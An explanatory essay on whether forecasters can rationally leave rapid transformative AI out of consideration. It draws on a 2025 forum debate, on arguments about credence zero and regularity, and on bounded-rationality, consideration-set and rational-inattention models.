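# Whether forecasters can rationally exclude hypotheses about transformative AI from consideration

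## The dispute over giving rapid transformative AI no credence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. People who forecast it usually give a probability that it will arrive by a certain date, such as 10% by 2030 or 50% by 2050. Some sceptics of its rapid arrival, meaning within years or a decade or two, give no such figure. They understand the claim but don't count it among the possibilities worth weighing, much as someone booking a holiday in Denmark doesn't weigh the chance of a coup there. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied how people with limited time and information decide which possibilities to consider, and whether they do so rationally. The question came up directly in 2025, in the comments on a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users try to work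 out how to do the most good and often worry about AI.

Writers in this dispute use different definitions of the AI they are forecasting. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, means "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", mainly systems that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. Forum writers more often argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A machine could be transformative without being AGI. One that drove cars, loaded dishwashers and worked on assembly lines, but could not do science, would upend the economy. So a low probability of AGI by some date does not imply a low probability of transformative AI by then.

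### The exchange under titotal's post

titotal, in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, reported from a conference on the computer simulation of materials at the scale of atoms and electrons. titotal, a pseudonymous physicist with a doctorate in the subject, went to every talk and looked over most of the 122 posters. About a quarter of each dealt with machine learning. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, came up in two offhand jokes. titotal also went back over two celebrated results. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a machine-learned component for the field's standard simulation method in 2021, and when other researchers tried it on a wider set of materials it gave no answer at all for about 30% of them. An automated laboratory had announced 43 new materials, and critics concluded that none of them was new. Machine learning had one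 solid success to its name, in models of the forces between atoms, which let researchers run on a laptop what used to need a supercomputer.

Next, titotal considered the broader objection that AI will replace physicists because it will replace all of science, and admitted to not knowing how to answer it because of not believing that superintelligence of that sort was coming soon. AI companies were running short of easily collected data and seemed to be getting diminishing returns, and titotal thought a change that large would show early signs at a physics conference. The post contained no long-term predictions, but titotal expected AI to remain a productivity tool for the next decade "and probably beyond".

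Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AGI, replied that titotal had buried the most important point. If automated science might come within 30 years, then so might a machine that could do the work of the field's leading professors for ten cents an hour, at ten times their speed and in thousands of copies. Byrnes himself thought that AGI was probably more than ten years off and would not grow out of the current kind of model. But he argued that nobody should be 95% sure that it is more than 30 years away. By his reckoning, there had been no LLMs seven years earlier, and until 2019 experts with the best available technology could not get a machine to pass an eighth-grade science test. He added that someone who puts the probability at 50% should not be called a sceptic, any more than someone who gives even odds to an alien invasion. He described neglecting a danger because it might not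 happen as a reversal of Pascal's wager.

titotal answered that AI winters, the long lulls in the field's progress, had lasted 30 years before, and that AI could not go from having no major effect on research to automating everything "in the span of a few years". The two were partly arguing about different hypotheses. Byrnes kept returning to 15 or 30 years and to methods nobody had yet heard of, while titotal was surest about the next decade and about the technology at hand.

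Byrnes was asking sceptics to admit to a probability, such as 5% or 50%, and act on it. A third participant suggested instead that sceptics like titotal "deliberately do not have a number". They find the arguments for rapid transformative AI so poorly founded that they deny the hypothesis "table stakes", the minimum a player needs to join a poker game, rather than studying the evidence and arriving at a probability below 1%. Byrnes had compared complacency about AGI to leaving a space heater next to the curtains. The commenter wrote that, to the sceptic, this warning sounds more like advice to keep the heater out of the house in case it summons the fire demon Asmodeus. The commenter thought that excluding a hypothesis in this way was a realistic form of bounded rationality, the standard of good reasoning for agents with limited time, memory and computing power. A perfect Bayesian would give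 every hypothesis a probability and make them all sum to one, but people don't do this in practice.

The commenter said this was their own interpretation of titotal and told others to go to the source. They were also no longer a settled sceptic. Results over the previous year had made them a lot more concerned about transformative AI, though from a low starting point. Their concern was more about politics and concentrated power than about machines escaping control.

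The commenter's interpretation only partly fits what titotal had written elsewhere. Arel (2023), in *What is the most convincing article, video, etc. making the case that...*, had asked forum users for reading that might persuade a hard-to-convince person that AI threatens human survival. When another user pressed for percentages, titotal prefaced the reply with "If you forced me to give numbers" and put the odds of a catastrophe killing about a billion people at 1 in 1,000 and the odds of extinction at 1 in 500,000. titotal had little confidence in these figures and doubted that forecasting was useful for unbounded, long-term predictions. But titotal added that the better arguments, those of Karnofsky and of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had probably raised the estimate for catastrophe, as one would expect of someone who assigns a small probability and is open to evidence. Neither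 figure is a probability of transformative AI, since AI could transform the economy without killing anyone. The commenter may therefore have described a position that some sceptics hold, but that titotal holds about only part of the question, if at all.

### Why zero is different from very small

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and most philosophers who use the notion expect credences to obey the rules of probability. They also expect people to revise them by conditionalisation: on learning some evidence E, and nothing else, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H given E. Suppose the old credence in H is exactly zero. The probability that H and E are both true cannot exceed the probability that H is true, so for any evidence with a positive probability

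P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

No amount of such evidence will raise a credence of zero. The problem is worse if the evidence is the arrival of transformative AI itself. Someone who gave that event zero credence would have to divide by zero to update on it, so conditionalisation doesn't define a new credence.

Evidence can raise a very small credence substantially, but it cannot raise a credence of zero. If someone starts at 1 in 1,000 and then learns something a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, the odds go from 1:999 to 1000:999, and the credence rises to about one half. Starting from 1 in 500,000, the same evidence would raise it to about 0.2%, and a second, independent piece of equal strength would raise it to about two thirds.

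This is the main reason for a rule that philosophers call regularity, which says to give zero credence only to what is logically impossible. The statistician Dennis Lindley called his version Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, someone who gives zero credence to the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese would still give it zero after astronauts brought cheese back from the moon.

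Critics of regularity, the principle that every possibility should receive some positive credence, mostly appeal to infinite cases. An infinitely sharp dart must land somewhere on the board, but if probabilities are real numbers, the points on the board cannot all have a positive probability. Transformative AI by 2035 is not like a single point on a dartboard, so anyone who gives it zero credence needs a different justification.

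A sceptic who leaves the hypothesis out altogether runs into the same trouble if their credences are unconditional. Suppose a forecaster considers two futures for the next ten years, one in which AI is a modest productivity tool and one in which it stalls, and gives them credences of 0.7 and 0.3. These add up to 1, so if they are unconditional, they leave nothing for rapid transformative AI, and the forecaster has given it zero whether or not they meant to. The forecaster can avoid this by treating the credences as conditional on the future being one of these two, which leaves open how likely it is that the list is missing something. But conditionalisation then no longer covers every case, because it moves credence among the hypotheses on the list and cannot add one.

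### Five attitudes that look alike

A person who says "I don't take that seriously" could be in any of five states of mind. A bet helps to tell them apart, such as a ticket that pays $1,000 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035. For now, this example ignores the fact that $1,000 might be worth much more or much less in a transformed economy.

| Attitude | What the person would bet | On hearing new evidence | What would count as changing their mind |
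|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness: the possibility has not occurred to them, or does not come to mind | Nothing; they cannot price a ticket on something they have not thought of | They fit it to the possibilities they already have | Nothing yet, since they have no judgement to revise; first they must acquire the idea |
| Exclusion: they understand the possibility and leave it out | They quote no price, and plan as if the ticket were worthless | They do not weigh it for or against the hypothesis, unless it is striking enough to reopen the question | Putting the hypothesis back on the list |
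| Credence zero | They pay $0, and will sell tickets at any price above that | They stay at zero | Nothing that conditionalisation can bring about; they would have to throw out their old credences |
| Very low credence, say 0.1% | They buy below $1 and sell above it | They move the price up or down | A shift in the number, large or small |
| Suspended or imprecise credence, say anywhere from 0.1% to 30% | They buy below $1, sell above $300 and refuse in between | They revise every credence in the range | A range that moves or narrows |

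Unawareness is the easiest to rule out for the sceptics in this dispute. By 2023 titotal had read Russell's *Human Compatible*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and much else on the subject, as the replies to Arel show. Yet someone can know the general idea and be unaware of the particular form it will take. Byrnes suspected that AGI would come out of a line of research that works too badly at present for outsiders to have heard of it. If he is right, a forecaster who considered and rejected every known route to AGI would still have missed the one that leads to it.

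Excluding rapid transformative AI from consideration and giving it zero credence lead to the same behaviour most of the time. Either way, a person doesn't save less for retirement or change career because of it. The difference appears when the stakes are extreme. A person with zero credence ought to accept a penny for a ticket that pays out if rapid transformative AI arrives, and then sell a million more at the same price, because on their view the buyer cannot win. A person who has only excluded the hypothesis isn't committed to selling. They can treat the strange offer as a reason to stop and think, and it would be odd if they didn't. Similarly, a householder who has never planned around the demon Asmodeus need not agree to insure the whole street against him for nothing.

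In the forum post *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. The figure came from a post the month before, in which Bouchard argued that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely, less likely than the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the 2028 presidential election. Bouchard's reasons were that LLMs did well on benchmarks that software could grade automatically but much less well at paid work, that they coped badly with novelty, and that companies were finding it harder to improve them by making them bigger. Bouchard also held that general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning, which the AI systems of 2025 lacked.

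Bouchard did not exclude the hypothesis, but considered it at length and gave it a probability, or at least an upper bound. When asked about betting on another occasion, Bouchard was willing to wager large sums against AGI by January 2036. Such bets seemed to Bouchard like a sure profit, and the main worries were whether they were legal and whether the loser would pay.

The number also gave critics a specific claim to dispute. Byrnes agreed with Bouchard that LLMs would not lead to AGI, but thought that some other approach might get from obscure papers to AGI within seven years, given how far LLMs had come between 2018 and 2025. He said "under 0.1%" was far too confident, and that he would not have bothered to reply had Bouchard written "under 20%". The two figures differ by a factor of about 200, and each side can say what evidence would narrow the gap. In the earlier exchange with titotal,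 Byrnes first had to guess at the probability he was disputing. Bouchard had at first resisted giving odds, but found that without them readers did not grasp how unlikely he thought AGI was.

Figures this small are hard to pin down, though, so a forecaster may revise one without a change of mind. Later in November 2025, Bouchard lowered the ceiling to 1 in 5,000 after finding that the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight had once given about those odds to an independent presidential candidate. Nothing about AI had changed. Bouchard explained that the underlying intuition was also the same, and that the old number had expressed it poorly.

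Bets do not separate the smallest credences well either. Suppose that whoever settles the $1,000 ticket has a 2% chance of ruling wrongly, whatever the truth is. The ticket is then worth about $21 to a person with a credence of 0.1% and $20 to a person with a credence of zero, and nearly all of what either would pay is for the chance of a mistaken ruling. The two people differ in how they respond to evidence, but that difference may take years to appear.

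One forum user in effect recommended suspended credence to Bouchard, objecting that forecasting AGI is so speculative that putting numbers on it is more likely to obscure understanding than to help. A person who takes this view can decline to give a single number and still consider the hypothesis. If their credence ranges from 0.1% to 30%, the upper end can be reason enough to buy some insurance or fund some research. Someone who excludes the hypothesis has no upper end to consider. The phrase "deliberately do not have a number" is therefore ambiguous, since it describes both people, who may act very differently when the stakes are high. The vaguest form of suspension also prevents a person from learning about the hypothesis from ordinary evidence. If the range includes every credence strictly between 0 and 1, such evidence changes each credence in it but leaves the range as wide as before.

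Which hypothesis a person excludes also matters. The commenter described sceptics as dismissing near-term AGI built on LLMs. Byrnes, who did not expect AGI soon or from LLMs, might have largely agreed with them, but he objected to extending the dismissal to every kind of AGI over the next 30 years. A sceptic can consistently exclude near-term, LLM-based AGI while giving a credence of 20% to AGI of any kind within 30 years.

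Exclusion is the least familiar of the five attitudes, and the usual rules for credences barely cover it. Those rules are for spreading belief over a list of possibilities, and exclusion happens earlier, when the reasoner draws up the list. May a reasoner with limited time and information leave rapid transformative AI off it? If so, what should lead them to add it back, and what credence should they then give it, with no earlier credence to start from?

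## Whether limited time and attention justify exclusion

The commenter who called exclusion a realistic form of bounded rationality was relying on an argument about scarce resources. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have limited time, memory and attention.
2. Nobody can assign a credence to every hypothesis that bears on their decisions.
3. A rational person therefore leaves out a hypothesis when considering it would cost more than it is worth.
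4. For some people, rapid transformative AI is a hypothesis of that kind.
5. Those people can rationally leave it out.

Few people dispute that attention is limited, and simple arithmetic supports the claim that no one can assign a credence to every possibility. Thirty yes-or-no questions about the next decade have 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, or just over a billion. Assigning a credence to one combination per second, without stopping, would take 34 years. It is harder to establish how a forecaster can tell whether a hypothesis is worth considering, and whether excluding it is the only way to save the effort.

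### Small worlds and simplified beliefs

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he saw that nobody could follow it exactly. Doing so would mean choosing a detailed plan for one's whole life today, allowing for every way the world might turn out. He thought people instead reason about a "small world", in which a handful of states stand in for the vast number of states of the real one. He had no rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

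A small world in Savage's sense leaves out distinctions but still covers every possibility. Someone who saves for a pension and distinguishes only between good and bad stock markets has put every future with transformative AI into one of those two groups. But they then treat the outcome in each group as certain, as if the pension will be worth a known amount and buy a known amount. Savage accepted that people have to do this, and that uncertain consequences must "play the role of sure consequences" (quoted in Ross and Schroeder 2011, *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*). This second step excludes transformative AI, because the saver plans as though it could not affect what the money will buy.

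Ross and Schroeder illustrate the need for such shortcuts with the example of Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, which would leave him with a $5 fine. He compares a certain cost of $3 with an average cost of $4.50 and takes the express. Renzo also gives some credence to the possibilities that fares have gone up, that the train will be late, and that someone will mug him on the way, but the shop would close if he stopped to weigh them.

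How much accuracy a person loses in this way depends on what they are estimating. In an example from Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is. Their credence is 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and they put the chance of rain in those cities at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. They get a 0.772 chance of rain if they include all three cities, and 0.8 if they ignore Los Angeles and average the other two.

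The error of 0.028 is the credence in Los Angeles, 0.04, multiplied by the difference between the chance of rain there and the chance elsewhere. Since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, ignoring Los Angeles could not have changed the answer by more than 0.04. Errors in estimates of money or years of work have no such limit. Someone who ignores a 0.04 chance of losing $1 million underestimates their expected loss by $40,000.

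The person in Staffel's example also still has their credence of 0.04 in Los Angeles and can return to it when more depends on the answer, whereas a sceptic who has excluded rapid transformative AI has no earlier credence to return to. Examples like Renzo's and the tennis match therefore support ignoring a possibility in a single decision, but never giving it a credence at all requires a further argument.

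Philosophers also disagree about how much effort this kind of simplification saves. Staffel points out that if people had to recalculate all their other credences whenever they ignored something, they would replace one hard calculation with another. She concludes that they must use easier methods, which can leave their beliefs inconsistent. *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) makes the stronger claim that Ross and Schroeder's account does not solve the problem of limited minds.

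### The cost of considering a hypothesis

Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), advised people not to clutter their minds with trivialities. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises Harman's reasons in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* on The Brains Blog: forming useless beliefs wastes effort, memory has limited room, and a crowded memory is harder to search. Harman also held that people should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true.

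This advice doesn't clearly apply to transformative AI. A person with a pension has a stake in whether the economy will be unrecognisable in twenty years, even if they have never asked. And sceptics who already understand the hypothesis have it in memory, so excluding it would save them only the effort of weighing it and keeping their credence up to date.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who also wrote one of the first papers on machines more intelligent than people, distinguished two types of rationality. Someone with type I rationality maximises expected utility as though thinking took no time or effort. Someone with type II rationality takes that time and effort into account, and may leave some of their judgements inconsistent because resolving them isn't worth the effort. Good also proved in 1967 that, for a perfect reasoner, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.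 A person who does better by ignoring evidence must therefore be saving time or avoiding the risk of misreading it.

A simple test puts type II rationality into numbers. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis H, and c the cost of considering it. Let q be the chance that, if H is true, considering it will change the person's decision, and G what they would gain from the change. Considering H is then worthwhile if

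p × q × G > c.

Suppose a student is about to start a long professional training that rapid transformative AI would make useless. Reading the arguments on both sides and thinking them over would take 40 hours. If the hypothesis is true, doing so has a 0.2 chance of changing the student's choice, and a better choice would be worth 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If p is the probability that the hypothesis is true, the expected benefit is p × 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000p hours, which exceeds 40 hours when p is greater than 0.004, or 1 in 250.

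Byrnes would allow a probability of at least 5% for AGI within 30 years. If the student took p to be 5%, 40 hours of reading would have an expected return of 500 hours. With Bouchard's original ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the expected return would be at most 10 hours, and the student would do better to spend the 40 hours on something else.

The threshold varies a great deal from person to person, as these illustrative figures show.

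| Who is considering the hypothesis | c (hours) | q | G (hours) | Worth considering if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student choosing a long training | 40 | 0.2 | 50,000 | 0.004 |
| The same student, reading for just one hour | 1 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 0.001 |
| Retired person with few large decisions left | 40 | 0.01 | 2,000 | No value of p is high enough |
| Forecaster who knows the subject and is advising the student | 2 | 0.2 | 50,000 | 0.0002 |

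It can be worth reading about a hypothesis for an hour even if it isn't worth a week. A student with a credence of 0.002 in a hypothesis should read about it for an hour and continue only if what they find raises that credence.

The test leaves out the risk that considering the hypothesis will mislead the student. Suppose that, if rapid transformative AI is not coming, there is also a 0.2 chance that the reading will put the student off the training, and that this would cost them 500 hours. Reading is then worthwhile only if

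0.2 × (50,000p − 500(1 − p)) > 40,

which raises the threshold from 0.004 to about 0.014. The more easily a person falls for bad arguments, the more reason they have not to start reading.

### Where the probability comes from

The test requires a value for p, which someone who has excluded the hypothesis does not have. Working one out would involve much of the thinking they hoped to avoid. Staffel notes the same difficulty with everyday simplifications. Nobody can choose which chances of error to ignore by calculating expected utilities, because people simplify to avoid such calculations.

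Rough bounds solve part of this problem. The retired person in the table does not need to estimate p, because even if transformative AI were certain, considering it would take 40 hours and bring an expected gain of only 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 hours. Whenever q × G is less than c, a person can exclude the hypothesis without judging how likely it is. This is the clearest case for exclusion, and probably a common one, since most people could do little to prepare for transformative AI even if they knew it was coming.

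For the student, by contrast, q × G is 10,000 hours, so to justify leaving the hypothesis out, they have to judge that p is below 1 in 250. This yes-or-no judgement is easier than estimating p, but in making it the student puts an upper limit on their credence, as Bouchard did. The student has saved 40 hours of reading, but holds a low credence in the hypothesis rather than excluding it.

The difficulty of weighing every hypothesis also doesn't show that people should exclude some of them. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warned about philosophers who find one method too hard and infer that its rival must be the rational one. Other methods may also take little effort. A person could take a minute to settle on a rough figure such as 2%, or set aside some credence for "something not on my list". They could also suspend judgement, which *Epistemic Sanity* groups with forgetting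 and avoiding clutter as a way for limited reasoners to stay well placed to learn more truths.

A defender of exclusion can reply that a rough figure takes little effort to state but much more to maintain. A person who takes their 2% seriously has to work out what it means for their mortgage, pension and children's education, and then revise it whenever a new AI system comes out. This reply has some merit, but the person could use the figure only for the one or two decisions where it might matter.

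Even if considering the hypothesis would be a waste of time, that isn't evidence about whether it is true. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, Thorstad argues that people should inquire in whatever way does the most good, counting all the downsides, but that the downsides of inquiry have no bearing on what it is rational to believe. The retired person has a good reason not to spend 40 hours reading about AI, but that reason doesn't justify telling their grandchildren that transformative AI isn't coming.

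Some philosophers would object that people who knowingly neglect available evidence lose their justification for what they then believe. If so, the retired person's other expectations about the future would also be unjustified. *Opportunity costs and resource allocation problems* rejects this view because people are finite and always have to neglect some evidence. It recommends putting effort into the inquiries one expects to be most informative.

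### Deciding how long to think

The cost-benefit test also takes time to apply, so a person might wonder whether applying it is worthwhile, and then whether that question is worth their time. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. A person could simply pick an amount to save, first choose a method for deciding the amount, or first think about how to choose a method, and so on without end.

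Savage had seen the difficulty by 1967, when he imagined a bet on a remote digit of pi. According to his own theory, a person should calculate the digit before betting, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The economist Barton Lipman quoted this question at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) and tried to show that no paradox follows.

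In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take either $100 or a mystery sum, which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. They have all the information they need, but until they do the computation the sum is uncertain to them. They could try to compute it, or buy a book of algorithms, and they may not know how well either would work. Lipman starts with the available actions, adds every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them, then adds every way of reducing their uncertainty about those, and so on. He proved that this process eventually, possibly after infinitely many steps, reaches a fixed point, a set of options to which another round would add nothing. The person takes the option in the set that looks best to them. The economist goes through the sequence when building the model, so the person doesn't have to.

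On Lipman's account, a forecaster can stop thinking about transformative AI without inconsistency because stopping looks like the best option. But Lipman allows that people may be completely wrong about their options, so a sceptic can't use his result to show that stopping is best.

Thorstad doubts that a model with infinitely many levels describes anyone's real situation, since each further level of deliberation takes more effort and brings less benefit. He thinks people face only the first few levels, and that each has its own rational answer. At a high enough level, the answer may be to do nothing. Someone deciding whether to read about AI can therefore stop deliberating after briefly considering whether the reading is worthwhile, without first justifying that brief consideration.

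Ross and Schroeder conclude from the regress that some simplifications have to be automatic, and that people must be able to override them when a mistake would be costly. In their example, Sarah has heard that a sandwich is almond butter, and she gives it to a friend without considering that it might be peanut butter. When her visitor is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, she does consider this and gives him tuna instead, although her evidence is the same. A sceptic who excludes transformative AI out of habit should likewise be able to stop excluding it when a decision depends heavily on it.

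### Rules of thumb and their long-run results

People can also adopt a rule of thumb and judge it by its results over many cases, without estimating a probability for each hypothesis. Thorstad defends such rules partly because they save effort and partly because simple rules reliably do better than complicated ones in some settings. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) apply this idea to the long-term effects of everyday decisions, which may matter most but are nearly impossible to foresee. They argue that it can be rational to decide by methods that ignore these effects.

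Suppose the student's rule is to ignore any prediction that the world is about to change completely. Considering 250 such predictions at 40 hours each would take 10,000 hours, and considering one that is true is worth the same amount (0.2 × 50,000 hours). The rule is therefore worthwhile if fewer than 1 in 250 of these predictions come true. To judge the rule, the student needs to know how often predictions of this kind come true, but doesn't have to estimate the probability of transformative AI.

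That depends on which predictions count as the same kind. Religious prophecies that the world is about to end have all failed so far, while predictions that a technology already on sale will spread through the economy have done much better. Predictions of rapid transformative AI have something in common with both, and the student's rule does not determine which comparison is right.

Thorstad, a critic of the case for existential risk from AI, described his rule for choosing which arguments to answer in print on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025. People often asked him to respond to forum posts, blog posts and Discord chats, but he wanted to respond to arguments that met a higher academic standard. Around 2021 he found only one with enough standing, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds that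 of humans. David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers he respects, had both written about it. But Thorstad thought the hypothesis was already losing popularity by then, as people turned to arguments with better data behind them. An argument has to meet a higher standard to merit a published response than to merit consideration. Anyone who used Thorstad's rule to decide what to consider would hear about new arguments late, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI.

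A good rule can also lead to a bad decision. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad thinks it can be rational to trust quick answers in general, because checking all of them would take too long, but he still counts this answer as irrational. In the same way, a student with a sensible rule for ignoring predictions might still make an irrational choice, such as choosing training that the available evidence already counted against.

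### Laypeople and professional forecasters

The case for exclusion is strongest for a person with little spare time, little knowledge of AI and few decisions that depend on it. It is much weaker for a professional forecaster whose client asks about AI, because the forecaster already knows the subject and the client is paying for the time. Using the figures in the table, rapid transformative AI is worth considering at any probability above 1 in 5,000, which happens to be Bouchard's revised ceiling. If 1,000 students in the same position rely on one forecast, the threshold falls to 1 in 5 million. A forecaster whose client has asked for the probability of transformative AI cannot exclude it without refusing to answer. Lack of time is not a good reason to refuse, though the poor quality of the evidence may be.

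titotal falls somewhere between the two. A physicist has no duty to forecast AI, but titotal had already done much of the reading. Time already spent doesn't count towards c, so considering the hypothesis would have cost titotal little more. If someone in that position excludes it, the reason is more likely to be a low opinion of the arguments than a shortage of time.

Laypeople can also use a forecaster's estimate, which takes minutes instead of a week. If a competent forecaster has published one, a student has little excuse for leaving the hypothesis out. If every forecaster excluded the hypothesis to save time, each student would have to do the 40 hours of reading or have no estimate.

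For some professionals, though, c is large. An economist who forecasts growth to 2040 with a model fitted to past data might need months to add a scenario in which machines do most of the work. It can be reasonable to leave that scenario out, but the economist can still label the forecast "assuming no transformative AI". The label takes almost no effort to add and lets readers decide how much weight to give the possibility.

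## How people narrow the set of possibilities they consider

Shoppers ignore most of what is on sale. In 1969 the marketing theorists John Howard and Jagdish Sheth proposed that buyers choose from an "evoked set", the few brands they have in mind. Marketing researchers now usually call this the consideration set. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, collected the published measurements of its size. The median shopper considered four of the more than 30 shampoos on the market. For cars, the figures ranged from two in a Norwegian study to about eight in an American one.

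Whether a brand makes this short list matters more than how much people prefer it to the others on the list. In an earlier statistical analysis, Hauser found that knowing which brands people considered accounted for 78% of the uncertainty about their choices that his model could explain, and their preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%.

Hauser and Wernerfelt wanted to show that a rational shopper would have a short list. In their model, a product's value varies from one occasion to the next, and the shopper picks the best product on the list each time. If the list has n products with values u₁ to uₙ, and d is the cost of considering one more each time, the shopper should add it when

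E[max(u₁, …, uₙ, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > d.

The left-hand side is the rise in the expected value of the best product on the list. One of their examples is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a household's usual red is worth 10 on an ordinary evening and 2 with Greek food, which it eats one evening in ten. Retsina is worth 3 on an ordinary evening and 9 with Greek food. With only the red, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. With both, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. The household should therefore keep retsina in mind if the effort of doing so lowers that value by less than 0.7 an evening, even though retsina's average value is only 3.6.

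That rule is for products the shopper has already tried. For an untried product, the expected gain must also cover the one-off cost of learning about it, spread over future occasions. If d is 0.2 and the one-off cost is 0.6 an evening when spread this way, the household will keep retsina if it already knows the wine but will never try it otherwise.

The model doesn't explain where the shopper's expectations about an untried product come from. Hauser and Wernerfelt suppose that people form them with little effort, from hearsay and advertising. The student had the same difficulty in estimating p before doing the reading. It is worse for a claim about the future than for a bottle of wine, because the shopper can at least taste the wine.

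### Inferring what people considered

Economists usually see what people chose but not what they considered. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, showed how to infer one from the other with a single assumption. If a person isn't paying attention to an option, taking it away should not change what they do pay attention to. They call any way of narrowing the options that meets this condition an attention filter. In symbols, if Γ(S) is the part of the set S that the person considers, then

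Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Suppose someone chooses laptop A from A, B and C, but chooses B once C is withdrawn. Withdrawing C changed their choice, so they must have been considering it. They chose A over C, so they prefer A to C.

The condition holds both for people who have never heard of an option and for people who rationally decided that it wasn't worth inspecting. It also holds for many rules of thumb, such as looking only at the first page of search results. So a person's choices may not reveal whether they are unaware of a possibility or have excluded it. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, found that many other models of choice are special cases of this one, which makes it harder still to infer a person's reasoning from their behaviour. It is better to ask forecasters whether they have excluded rapid transformative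 AI than to infer it from their choices.

Chance can also affect which options a person considers. In a model by Manzini and Mariotti (2014), which *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) summarises, a person notices each option independently with a fixed probability and chooses the best of those they notice. If they notice the best brand 50% of the time and the second-best 80% of the time, they buy the best 50% of the time, the second-best 40% and neither 10%. An economist who observes choices from enough different sets of options can work out both the person's preferences and the probability that they notice each option.

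Forecasters read the same journals and go to the same conferences, so they tend to miss the same hypotheses. This makes a panel a weaker safeguard than it would be if its members noticed hypotheses independently. In that case, ten forecasters who each had a 30% chance of considering a hypothesis would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

### When optimal attention leaves an option out

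The theory of rational inattention assumes that acquiring information takes effort. People start with credences about the state of the world, decide how much to learn and then act. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) proves that people who do this optimally will consider only some of the available options, and gives exact conditions for which ones.

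Suppose a worker can carry on as usual, with a payoff of 0 whatever happens, or retrain for an economy transformed by AI. Retraining gains 3 if the transformation comes and loses 1 if it doesn't. Let p be the worker's credence in the transformation, and let λ be the price of information in the same units as the payoffs. In the standard version of the theory, which measures information as Claude Shannon did, the worker doesn't consider retraining at all if

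p × e^(3/λ) + (1 − p) × e^(−1/λ) ≤ 1.

When λ is 1, a worker doesn't consider retraining if their credence p is about 3.2% or lower. A worker who starts at 10% looks into the question until their credence reaches either 3.2% or 64%. They carry on as usual at 3.2% and retrain at 64%, which happens about 11% of the time. These two end points are the same for every starting credence between them. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) uses this fact to describe consideration sets. People can consider a group of options only if some weighted average of the credences at which they would choose them equals the credence they started with. A worker who starts at 2% can't consider both options, because every weighted average of 3.2% and 64% is above 2%. If information is three times as hard to get, so that λ is 3, the lower limit rises to about 14%.

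This result shows only that a busy person can rationally ignore retraining, not that they can rationally ignore transformative AI. The calculation depends on the worker's credence in transformative AI, even when that credence is as low as 2%.

Leaving out a hypothesis can also lead people to overlook options. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that, for a wide class of information costs, a person never needs to consider more options than there are states of the world. Someone who distinguishes only good and bad stock markets needs to consider at most two plans. If they have left out a transformed economy, they have no reason to consider a plan that would be useful only in that economy.

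*Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) comes closer to exclusion. It gives conditions under which a person who learns optimally ends up giving zero credence to an event they had thought possible. But they do so because they received a signal that would have been impossible if the event were real. They ruled the event out by investigating it, whereas a sceptic who excludes a hypothesis hasn't investigated it.

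Other work casts doubt on how often people ignore an option completely. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) adds the effort of telling options apart to the model, and a person then has some chance of ending up with any characteristic on offer. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment in which people chose among lotteries, and even the least popular option attracted 6% of choices.

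A consideration set may also be the wrong model for a subject as complicated as AI. Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1* that the model assumes people either understand an option fully or learn nothing about it. He thinks this suits a choice among many simple options better than a choice among a few complex ones. Most people who dismiss transformative AI know something about it, and what they know may come from one weak argument.

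### The fault-tree experiment

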